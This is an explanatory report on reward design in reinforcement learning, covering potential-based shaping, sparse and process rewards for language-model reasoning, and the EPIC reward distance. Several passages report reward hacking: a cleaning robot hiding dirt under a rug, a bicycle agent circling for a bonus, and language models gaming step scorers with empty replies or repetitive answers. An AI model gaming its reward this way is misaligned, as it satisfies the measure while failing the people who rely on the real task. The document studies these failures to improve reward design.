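From A, going to G and staying there now returns 3 + 2/3 × 9 = 9, and shuttling returns 0. Both returns are the same as without shaping because A has a potential of 0. From B, going to G and staying there returns 6.67 instead of 10, and shuttling returns −3.33 instead of 0, so both returns are 10/3 lower.

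Because the potentials cancel, the added reward lowers the value of every policy in a state by that state's potential. This preserves the gaps between all policies, not just which policy is optimal. The agent that tosses a coin in A therefore still has a regret of about 0.82. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) points out that the argument also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, because it is about trajectories.

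Shaping can change the order of trajectories that start in different states. Before shaping, the best trajectory from B had a return of 10 and the best one from A had a return of 9. After shaping, the best return from B is 6.67 and the best from A is still 9, so the order is reversed. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of trajectories, or of probability distributions over them, only if they have the same distribution of starting states. Anyone who checks a shaped reward by comparing returns should therefore compare trajectories that start in the same state.

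The word "potential" comes from physics. A hiker who walks any loop climbs as far as they descend. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) develops this analogy into a version of calculus in which potential shaping is the gradient of the potential.

Potential-based shaping would have helped the participants who tried to reward agents for not being thirsty in the Hungry Thirsty game. They could have assigned a positive potential to the states without thirst instead of giving a reward at every step without thirst. The agent would then gain reward when it drank, lose a little at each step while it was not thirsty, and lose the rest when thirst returned. Drinking forever would earn no more from the shaping than any other behaviour.

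### Any other bonus fails somewhere

The converse means that for any added term that is not potential shaping, there are some dynamics and some true reward for which the term changes the optimal policies. In that case, according to Gleave and colleagues, the old and new sets of optimal policies do not overlap. Such a term can still be harmless in some tasks, as the bonus of 2 was.

A short argument shows this when the bonus depends only on the states before and after a move. If, from each state, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total on every possible trajectory, then minus that total works as a potential, so the bonus is potential shaping. For any other bonus, some environment must let the agent choose to collect more or less of it. If the true reward in that environment is minus half the bonus, the best policy collects as little of the bonus as it can. Adding the bonus changes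 the reward to plus half the bonus, so the best policy then collects as much as it can.

Small departures from the formula can also change what the agent does. Suppose a designer leaves out the discount factor and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the corridor, let B have a potential of 20 and let A and G have 0. Moving to B then adds 20 and staying there adds nothing, so the return from stopping in B is 20. Going on to G adds −20 one step later, which is discounted to −18, so the return is 20 − 18 + 9 = 11 and the agent stops in B instead. Under the correct formula, moving to B adds 18 and each further step in B adds −2. The discounted total for stopping in B is then 0, while the return from going to G is still 9, so the agent goes to G.

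*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that rewards written by a language model do not enforce the discount correction, so they are not guaranteed to be harmless. It adds that giving a bonus only once for reaching a milestone stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which trajectory is best. For instance, if only one of two routes passes the milestone, the bonus favours that route.

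*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the converse has to mention the dynamics. The total contribution of a bonus is the sum, over all transitions, of its size times how often the policy makes that transition, with later visits discounted. Potential shaping cancels whatever the transition probabilities are, because every arrival in a state is followed by a departure from it. Other bonuses can also cancel, for example if their expected value is the same for every action in every state, but only under the transition probabilities the designer assumed. A designer who is sure of the dynamics can therefore make more kinds of changes, including S′-redistribution, which the STARC distances take into account, but the reward may no longer be safe in a different environment.

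### Scaling and constant shifts

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return and regret by that number, so the order of all policies stays the same. Gleave and colleagues combine this with the theorem and treat two rewards as equivalent if positive scaling and potential shaping turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for all dynamics and starting states.

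Adding a constant c to every reward is a form of potential shaping. If every state has the potential c / (γ − 1), the shaping on every transition is (γ − 1) × c / (γ − 1) = c. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises every return by 10 and changes nothing else.

This is no longer true if episodes end at different times, because the agent collects the constant more often in a longer episode. Suppose the corridor task ends as soon as the agent enters G, with a reward of 1 for that step. Walking there from A takes two steps and is worth 0.9. Adding c to every reward makes the walk worth 0.9 + 1.9c and staying in A forever worth 10c, so if c is greater than 1/9, the agent does best by never finishing.

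A negative constant has the opposite effect. If a hole next to A ends the episode with no reward of its own, jumping in is worth c, which is more than walking to G is worth when c is below −1. A designer who subtracts a little at each step to make the agent hurry may therefore give it a reason to end the episode in any way it can.

Subtracting 0.05 from the reward at every step was harmless in the Hungry Thirsty experiments only because all episodes were the same length. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an earlier analysis of constant shifts overlooked the problem they cause in tasks where episodes end.

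### Why the last state needs a potential of zero

The same problem affects potential shaping in general. In an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term remains, and it depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent can influence.

In an example from Grześ, an agent can move from its current state to g₁ for a reward of 0 or to g₂ for a reward of 100, and either move ends the episode. The current state has a potential of 0, g₁ has 1,000, and g₂ has 10. After shaping, the reward for moving to g₁ is 1,000γ and the reward for moving to g₂ is 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers g₁, the wrong exit, whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every discount factor that people use.

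Setting the potential to zero in any state where an episode ends fixes the error. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent had built up, so the shaping rewards again add up to −Φ(s₀). Grześ points out that the condition Ng and colleagues placed on rewards for leaving a goal state does not prevent the error, because the goal's potential is part of the reward for the step into that state.

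Grześ also applies the rule to time limits. If an episode stops at a state in the middle of the map, that state's potential must be zero in that episode, but it can keep its usual value in others. Breaking this rule may do little harm in long episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential at a limit of 324 steps, where a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the leftover term to about 4% of the potential.

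Setting the last potential to zero can reward the agent for failing. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as a potential, which is negative until the agent arrives. Any step that ends the episode then raises the potential to zero and earns a bonus, even a step into lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate this bonus for a small grid, where the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal divided by the distance at the start. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns about 0.5 from the shaping, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

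The shaping rewards add up to the same total over an episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so entering the lava is never optimal. But early in training, the agent has little to guide it except the rewards for single steps, and in the experiments, shaping did increase deaths at that stage.

The potentials can still cancel when they change during training, as Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the added reward for each move has to use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Each potential is then added once and subtracted once, at the same size. Many algorithms store transitions and learn from them again later. If a program updates only one of the two potentials in a stored transition, they no longer match and this proof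 does not apply.

### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains what potential shaping does during learning. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates, for each action in each state, the return the agent can expect after taking that action. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a fraction of the way toward the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

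Suppose two learners go through the same experiences. One receives shaping and starts with zeros in its table. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts with each state's potential as the estimate for every action in that state. In the corridor with potentials 0, 10/3 and 10/3, both first move from A to B. The difference is 3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 3 for the first learner and 0 + 0.9 × 10/3 − 0 = 3 for the second.

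Wiewiora proves that the corrections remain equal, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates in a state, so with those rules the two learners behave identically. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that this extends to neural networks or to rules that depend on the absolute size of the estimates.

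Potential shaping is therefore a first guess about the value of each state, which the agent gradually corrects through experience. The best guess is the true value under an optimal policy. In the corridor, those values are 9 for A and 10 for both B and G. If these values are used as potentials, every correct move has a total reward of 0 and every mistake immediately gives a total reward of −0.9 or less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can act perfectly. However, a designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent.

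A poor guess can make learning slower than it would be without shaping. An agent has to reach the goal at least once before it can find the best route. Wiewiora cites earlier results that this may take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low, but only polynomial time if they are too high and the environment has no randomness. High estimates help because every action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it tries the others.

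Müller and Kudenko add that the overall level of the potentials matters, as well as their order. With positive potentials and a discount factor of 0.9, a move has to raise the potential by more than a ninth of its current value, or the shaping penalises it even though it goes in the right direction. They propose adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state except terminal ones. The constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged but affects which moves look good at first. It also changes the reward for the last step of an episode, so it may attract the agent to all terminal states or keep it away from all of them.

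### A correct optimum that the agent may not reach

By the theorem, potential shaping preserves the optimal policy of whatever reward the designer starts with, so it cannot correct a wrong one. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small world in which a robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward came from a sensor that could not distinguish binned dirt from hidden dirt. Osei added potential shaping based on distance to help the robot find the dirt sooner. The trained robot covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin.

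The guarantee also does not cover how long the agent takes to reach the optimum. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls it "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement" and notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

For example, if A in the corridor has a potential of 100 and B and G have a potential of 0, the added reward is −100 for leaving A and −10 for each step spent staying there. Over an endless trajectory, leaving for G returns −91 and staying returns −100, so leaving is still better by 9.

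By Wiewiora's result, a Q-learner with this shaping behaves like one whose initial estimate of the return is 100 for every action in A. Suppose it has already corrected its estimate for moving right to the true value of 9. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step in A lowers the estimate for staying by only 1%, so the learner has to stay 240 times before that estimate drops below 9 and it switches to moving right. If training stops before then, the trained agent never leaves A, even though the optimal policy under its reward is to walk straight to G.

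The theorem guarantees that this agent's regret is the same under the shaped reward as under the original one, but a designer can't use it to predict whether that regret will end up at 0 or 9. Some of the agents that Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained with correctly constructed potentials never learned their task.

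## Experiments on sparse and intermediate rewards

Designers add intermediate rewards because an agent may otherwise never reach the outcome they want. These rewards can change how fast the agent learns, which policy is optimal, or both.

### Why rare rewards are slow to learn from

Suppose an agent earns a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions. If it chooses at random, it needs 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about a million, to earn the reward. Every attempt before that returns 0, which gives the agent no basis for preferring one attempt to another. Each additional choice doubles the average number of attempts, which reaches about a billion with 30 choices.

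How bad this is depends on what the agent can observe. If every wrong choice visibly sends it back to the start, an agent that remembers what it has tried needs at most 21 attempts, because it makes each mistake only once. If nothing visible happens until the end, as with a combination lock, memory only keeps the agent from repeating failed combinations, and it still needs about half a million attempts on average. With a small reward for each correct choice, the agent would open the lock on its second attempt. After the first, it would know all 20 answers, since any action that earned nothing must be the wrong one of the two.

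An agent that receives a reward still has to work out which of its actions led to it, which is called the credit assignment problem. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains it with a rider who turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back, and falls over. The penalty for falling does not show which turn caused the fall, which ones delayed it, or what the rider should have done instead.

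A common remedy is to keep a trace for every choice of action. The trace grows when the agent makes that choice and then fades, typically halving about every 35 time steps. When a penalty arrives, most of it is assigned to the choices with the largest traces.

Randløv describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle with a penalty for falling as its only reward. Across 40 agents, it took an average of about 500 falls before the agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven metres. The reward was sparse, but an untrained rider falls all the time, so every attempt produced some feedback, whereas a reward given only for success provides none until the agent first succeeds.

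Randløv also points out that a designer who uses sparse rewards does not have to know how to solve the task. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program trained on more than a million games against itself and was close to expert strength by 1995. It played one opening differently from the experts, and an analysis of the probabilities showed that its way was better. Rewarding it for playing like an expert would have discouraged that discovery.

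### The bicycle that had to reach a goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set a harder task, in which the agent had to balance and also ride to a goal a kilometre away. An untrained agent acting at random would almost never reach the goal, so they added a bonus for riding towards it, which led the agent to ride in circles.

The agent had learned successfully, because the circling, as Randløv and Alstrøm wrote, "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The bonus had changed the optimal policy, which potential-based shaping would have preserved.

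Rewards for subgoals carry the same risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes a warning from Sutton and Barto's textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal. Potentials make it possible to use subgoals anyway. In one of Ng and colleagues' test tasks, an agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole route. The state records which flags have been collected, so the agent cannot gain the same increase twice.

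About twenty years later, researchers using newer algorithms trained a single agent to balance the bicycle and steer it to the target without an intermediate reward or any other shaping.

### How a good guess shortens the search

Potential shaping does not change which policy is optimal, but that does not show that it helps an agent learn. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied how many fewer attempts an agent needs if it starts with a rough estimate of each state's value.

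Gupta and colleagues began with an existing algorithm that explores optimistically, treating anything untried as if it were as good as possible. It gives each action a bonus roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of times that action has been tried. This avoids the million attempts of random search, because the agent heads for whatever it has tried least. But in the worst case, even the best general exploration method has to visit every state at least once. They think this is why practitioners usually prefer shaping to dedicated exploration methods.

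Their version makes the exploration bonus smaller where the guess is low, and caps the estimated value of each state at the guess multiplied by a safety factor β. This factor has to be large enough that the cap is never below the true optimal value.

The guess reduces exploration mainly by putting a ceiling on the value of each place. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor with 100 steps to take and a reward of 1 for every step at a goal somewhere to the left. The best route earns 60. Without a guess, an optimistic agent assumes that each unvisited place on the right could be worth up to 100, so it has to explore there. If the guess puts a ceiling of 40 on the first place to the right, the agent needs only a few visits there before its estimate for turning right falls below 60. It then stops going that way, and everything further to the right stays unexplored. The number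 of visits needed to rule out an action grows at most with the inverse square of the gap, here 60 − 40 = 20, so a vaguer guess, whose higher ceiling narrows the gap, can require many more visits.

Gupta and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total regret during learning. Its main term grows with the square root of the product of the number of attempts and the number of states that the guess has not ruled out. Based on this term, ruling out half the states halves the number of attempts needed to reduce average regret to a given level. The states that the guess rules out add a term to the bound that grows only logarithmically.

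The experiments tested this in three simulated mazes: an open grid, a corridor with the goal at the far end, and a double corridor with the start in the middle. Using the guess in both ways usually worked best, followed by the ceiling alone. The benefit was large in the double corridor, where half the maze is irrelevant, and small in the single corridor, where there is nothing to rule out. Moderately inaccurate guesses did little harm, but very inaccurate ones slowed learning, especially in corridors with only one or two ways to the goal.

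The intermediate information changed the learning speed but not the optimum, because a ceiling above the true value can never exclude the best route. This result may not carry over to practice, for two reasons. First, the guesses in the simulations were distorted copies of the true optimal values, which a designer does not have. Second, the algorithm uses the guess to limit its estimates and never adds it to the reward, so the proof does not apply to ordinary shaping bonuses. Gupta and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly write heuristic rewards, which can change the optimum.

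### A cleaning robot with sound shaping and a faulty sensor

Osei's cleaning robot, which hid dirt under a rug, separates the two effects well because it had both a wrong proxy reward and a correctly designed intermediate reward. The robot works for 40 steps on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin, and it can carry one unit of dirt at a time. The sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the proxy reward is 1 whenever that count rises by one. Covering a patch or picking up dirt raises the count immediately. Taking the dirt to the bin adds nothing to the proxy reward, although the true reward counts only deliveries.

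Osei first checked two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One always covered dirt and ended with an average sensor reading of 24.0 and no deliveries. The other always used the bin and ended with an average reading of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. The proxy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer using the bin, and covering dirt is quicker.

The shaping was used because only four of the 25 cells hold dirt, and random exploration seldom finds them. Its potential was minus the distance to the nearest dirt or, if the robot was carrying dirt, minus the distance to the bin and then to the next patch. Shaping could at most change the speed of learning, and Osei reports no run without it to show by how much. The robot covered only two patches when it could have covered all four, so it did not maximise even the proxy.

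The alternative added a penalty of 2 for each covered patch and for any dirt still in the robot's hands at the end. A delivered unit still earned 1. A covered one now earned 1 − 2 = −1, less than leaving it on the floor. This change did alter the optimum:

| | Proxy only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered (of 4) | 0 | 2 |

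The 23 in the first column is probably a mistake, since the count starts at 20 and two covered patches would make it 22. Osei writes that the second robot abandoned no dirt, but it recorded a penalty count of 1 with no patches covered, so it was still carrying one unit when time ran out.

Besides the penalty, the second robot had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of delivering dirt rather than covering it. The demonstrations seem to have been essential, because in an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the robot's memory and its deliveries fell back towards zero despite the penalty. A correct optimum was not enough while it remained hard to learn, since delivering dirt takes a long sequence of actions and covering it takes only one.

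Osei proves that, in this world, the proxy's total gain always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, so the penalty exactly measures the gap between proxy and true reward. This also limits what the method can do elsewhere, because a designer who can detect every covered patch and every undelivered unit could work out the deliveries and reward those directly.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

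Developers who train language models to reason can similarly reward only a correct final answer, or also score each reasoning step. A model trained to score steps is called a process reward model.

Mathematical reasoning resembles the combination lock as a learning problem. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat everything written so far as the state and the next step as the action. Two solutions that differ in one early step never share a state again, so tracking visited states helps very little.

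Early work by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) scored steps by whether they were mathematically correct and relevant, and Lightman's team had human raters label them. Developers mainly used such scores to choose among finished answers, and the scores work well for that. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested their own step scorer on the MATH benchmark, using 1,024 answers per problem from an older model. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer that the step scores favoured 62.6%.

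Using a score to choose among answers is less risky than training on it, because the model that writes the answers does not adapt to the scorer's mistakes. Before Setlur and colleagues' work, training with automatically generated step scores had improved results by only 1–2% over training with outcome rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model whose reasoning training used no learned reward for either answers or steps. A program checked each mathematical answer against the known solution and ran code against test cases. The model received a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

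DeepSeek gives two reasons for avoiding learned rewards. In large-scale training, the model finds ways to get a high score without reasoning well (reward hacking), and retraining the scorer to keep up takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek tried step scores early on but, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), dropped them partly because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also hypothesized that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover, much as expert openings would have limited Tesauro's program.

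The sparse reward worked because the model succeeded often enough to learn from it. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to every question. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem gets at least one of 16 independent attempts right about 93% of the time. The algorithm weights each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of about 3.9, and the others get about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the question contributes nothing. Credit assignment within an answer is crude, since every step of a correct answer gets the same weight, including any useless ones.

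DeepSeek did deliberately change the optimum by adding one reward. The model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so a later version also earned reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues reward each step for progress, which they define as the change in the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. They argue against measuring a step's correctness because a model may need a trivial or even mistaken step to reach that answer.

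Ranking steps by progress, the change in the probability of success, can favour a different step from ranking them by the probability itself. In one of the paper's examples, a step from a promising partial solution lowers the probability of success by 0.05, and a step from a less promising one raises it by 0.20. A search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest probabilities keeps the first step and discards the second.

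To measure progress, another model, called the prover, finishes the solution many times from before and after each step. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover succeeds even after a useless step, such as restating the question, and a very weak one fails whatever the step, so measured progress is close to zero in both cases. Using the model being trained as its own prover gives exactly the same updates as outcome rewards alone. A prover somewhat weaker than the model can help the model improve.

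The progress reward closely resembles potential shaping. If the potential Φ of a partial solution is the prover's probability of finishing it correctly, then the progress of a step is Φ(after) − Φ(before), which is the shaping formula with a discount factor of 1. Over a whole answer the intermediate potentials cancel, so total progress is the outcome reward minus the constant Φ(start), and adding it to the outcome reward would not change which answers are best.

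The training rule that Setlur and colleagues use differs from this in one respect. It credits a step with the model's own expected success and the progress made in that step, but not with later progress. If it counted later progress too, the terms would cancel, and the average update would point in the same direction as under outcome rewards alone. The benefit depends on leaving the later terms out, but without them the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. For example, a step that lowers the prover's chances by 0.2 but prepares a later gain of 0.5 is penalized by 0.2 and gets no credit from the progress term for the 0.5, so only the model's own expected success can offset the penalty.

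In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning with progress rewards needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples as learning with an outcome scorer, and its final accuracy was more than 6% higher. The trained models also solved some hard problems that the original model had not solved even with a very large number of samples.

### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

Cheng and colleagues argue that step scores fail in training largely because reinforcement learning sums rewards. They show an answer with three planning steps and six steps that attempt a solution. The returns they print imply scores of 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99 for the planning steps, and 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32 for the others. The scorer correctly gave the mistaken steps negative scores. But the whole answer totals 2.54 and the planning steps alone total 2.71, so a model that plans and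 then stops gets more reward than one that goes on to attempt the problem.

The model learned to do that in training. Each reward value looks sensible on its own, and the error appears only when the values are added up, as with the reward that kept the Hungry Thirsty agent drinking.

Their remedy is to judge an answer by its worst step, in this case −0.70, so adding more good steps earns nothing. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get no credit. In practice, the program approximates this by weighting low scores much more heavily. Each weight depends on all the other steps in the answer, so the reward is no longer defined on single transitions.

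With summed scores, training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. When solutions were judged by their worst step instead, training with the same scores matched the accuracy of outcome rewards on one benchmark with about 30% as many updates. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on all five benchmarks for three Alibaba models. In the last column, known answers covered only a tenth of the training problems.

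| Model | Before training | Known answers only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

The combination scored highest for every model. For the model that reached 53.3, though, nearly all of the gain over step scores alone came from one benchmark, where its score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Its average on the other four rose by only 0.6 points.

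Using the minimum does not fix the optimum either. The three planning steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, far above the −0.70 of the full attempt, so stopping early still scores higher. In every run that used only step scores, the model eventually learned a more extreme version of this. In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, this happened around update 270. Step scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply, and the model replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. These replies received high scores because the scorer processes an answer from the beginning and cannot detect that no solution will follow. The figures in the table come from the best version saved during training, which would have been hard to identify without known answers.

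The step scores therefore changed both the speed of learning and the optimal policy. Mixing in the known answers prevented the empty replies, but answer checks can also reward bad answers. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. The model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checking program accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

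*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, still endorses DeepSeek's reasoning that mathematics and code do not need step scores when a program can check the answer. It adds that rewarding only the outcome may not be enough for tasks such as creative writing. For such tasks, DeepSeek had to use learned rewards, with one model scoring helpfulness and another safety. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on the preference-based reward could lead to reward hacking.

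## How EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions

Potential shaping is a provably harmless way to change a reward. However, a designer usually has two finished reward functions without knowing how one could be transformed into the other. Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) for this situation. The EPIC distance is zero when two rewards differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping.

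### Why subtracting one reward from the other fails

The obvious way to compare two rewards is to subtract one from the other on every transition, square the differences, average them and take the square root. The corridor of A, B and G, where the true reward is 1 for each step that ends in G, has nine pairs of a current and a next state. EPIC counts all nine, including A to G and G to A, which are impossible moves.

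Of the two altered versions of this reward described earlier, one adds potential shaping, with potentials of 0 for A and 10/3 for B and G, and keeps the same optimal policies. The other adds a bonus of 3 for moving from A to B, which makes it optimal to shuttle between A and B forever. Over the nine pairs, the root-mean-square difference from the true reward is 2.13 for the shaped version and 1 for the bonus version. Measured by subtraction, the harmful bonus version is therefore closer to the true reward than the harmless shaped version.

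Differences in scale cause a similar problem. Rewards of 100 and 1 for reaching G are equivalent but 57 apart, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are opposite but only about 0.012 apart.

Defining the distance as the smallest difference between any equivalent of one reward and any equivalent of the other would always give zero, because both rewards can be scaled down as close to zero as one likes and remain equivalent to the originals. Gleave and colleagues also considered fixing the scale of one of the two rewards. The result can then depend on which reward comes first, and in large tasks computing it requires a search that may return the wrong answer.

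Another fix is to compare returns on whole trajectories. This fails when trajectories start in different states, because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return. Suppose there are two starting states, and both rewards are shaped with the same potential, which is huge in one of those states. Every trajectory from that state has a very low return under both rewards, so the returns are almost perfectly correlated, however different the rewards were before shaping.

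### The canonical form

EPIC first replaces each reward with a standard version, its canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. This requires a distribution over states and another over actions, both of which the user chooses. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state come from these distributions, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. The canonical reward is

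C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Each of the last three terms removes part of what shaping adds. If someone shapes R with a potential Φ whose average over states is Φ̄, the four terms change as follows:

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γm(s′) | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γM | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The second row cancels the potential of the next state, the third cancels the potential of the current state, and the fourth cancels the averages that the second and third leave behind. The column adds to zero, so the canonical form is unchanged. The fourth row cancels those averages only because the current and next states come from the same distribution.

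The formula also shows that the canonical reward is the original reward shaped using m as the potential, plus a constant, so both have the same optimal policies in an infinite-horizon discounted task. Gleave and colleagues also point out that the average canonical reward for leaving any state is zero, which is a quick way to check a calculation.

EPIC deliberately treats every state as a possible next state when it computes the averages, whatever the current state and action are. It uses no information about the transition dynamics, so it can include transitions that are impossible in training but might become possible after deployment. A drawback, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is that a learned reward may be inaccurate on transitions unlike those in its training data.

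### The Pearson distance

The second stage compares the two canonical rewards using their Pearson correlation, ρ, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if one set rises in exact proportion to the other, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. EPIC turns the correlation into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

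The correlation depends on how much weight each transition gets, which a third distribution, the coverage distribution, determines. Multiplying either reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not affect the correlation, so the distance ignores scale. (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) states this for any multipliers, but they have to be positive. Multiplying one of two identical rewards by −1 changes their distance from 0 to 1.)

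A distance of 0 means one canonical reward is a positive multiple of the other on every transition the coverage distribution includes. If the distribution includes all transitions, the two rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics. At a distance of 1, one canonical reward is a negative multiple of the other, as with rewards of 1 and −1 for reaching G, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

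A distance of about 0.71, or √½, means that the canonical rewards are uncorrelated. The first misspecified reward for the corridor, which gave 2 for every step ending in B and 1 for every step ending in G, is at exactly this distance from the true reward. It made the agent stop in B and lose all of its true return. A reward made of random numbers would probably be at about the same distance, so being uncorrelated with the true reward is no reassurance.

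Between these points, the distance does not change linearly with correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22, and a correlation of 0.99 still gives 0.07. The distance is undefined if either reward is constant or consists only of shaping, because its canonical form is then zero everywhere and its correlation with any other reward is undefined.

### The corridor worked out by hand

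In the corridor, each reward depends only on the current and next states, so the calculation can leave out actions. The averages weight all three states equally, the correlation weights all nine state pairs equally, and γ is 0.9.

Under the true reward, one of the three moves out of each state gives 1, so m is 1/3 for every state and M is 1/3. So the canonical reward is the true reward minus 1/3.

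Under the shaped reward, the three moves out of A give 0, 3 and 4, so m is 2.33 for A. It is −1 for B and for G, and M is 0.11. The canonical value for moving from A to B is therefore

3 + 0.9 × (−1) − 2.33 − 0.9 × 0.11 = −0.33,

the same as for the true reward. With the bonus of 3 instead of shaping, m is 1.33 for A and 0.33 for B and G, and M is 0.67. The same move now has a canonical value of 3 + 0.9 × 0.33 − 1.33 − 0.9 × 0.67 = 1.37.

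| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Reward with bonus | Canonical, true and shaped | Canonical, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.73 |
| A to B | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.33 | 1.37 |
| A to G | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.63 |
| B to A | 0 | −3.33 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.27 |
| B to B | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.63 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| G to A | 0 | −3.33 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.27 |
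| G to B | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.63 |
| G to G | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

In both canonical columns, the three values for each starting state add up to zero, apart from rounding. The true and shaped rewards have identical canonical forms, so their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0.

To compare the true reward with the one that includes the bonus, multiply the two canonical values in each row and add up the products, which gives 0.1. The squares add up to 2 in the first canonical column and 4.02 in the second. Both columns have an average of zero, so the correlation is

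ρ = 0.1 / √(2 × 4.02) ≈ 0.035,

and the distance is √((1 − 0.035) / 2) ≈ 0.69. By this measure, the reward with the bonus is almost unrelated to the true reward, even though the two differ on only one move in nine.

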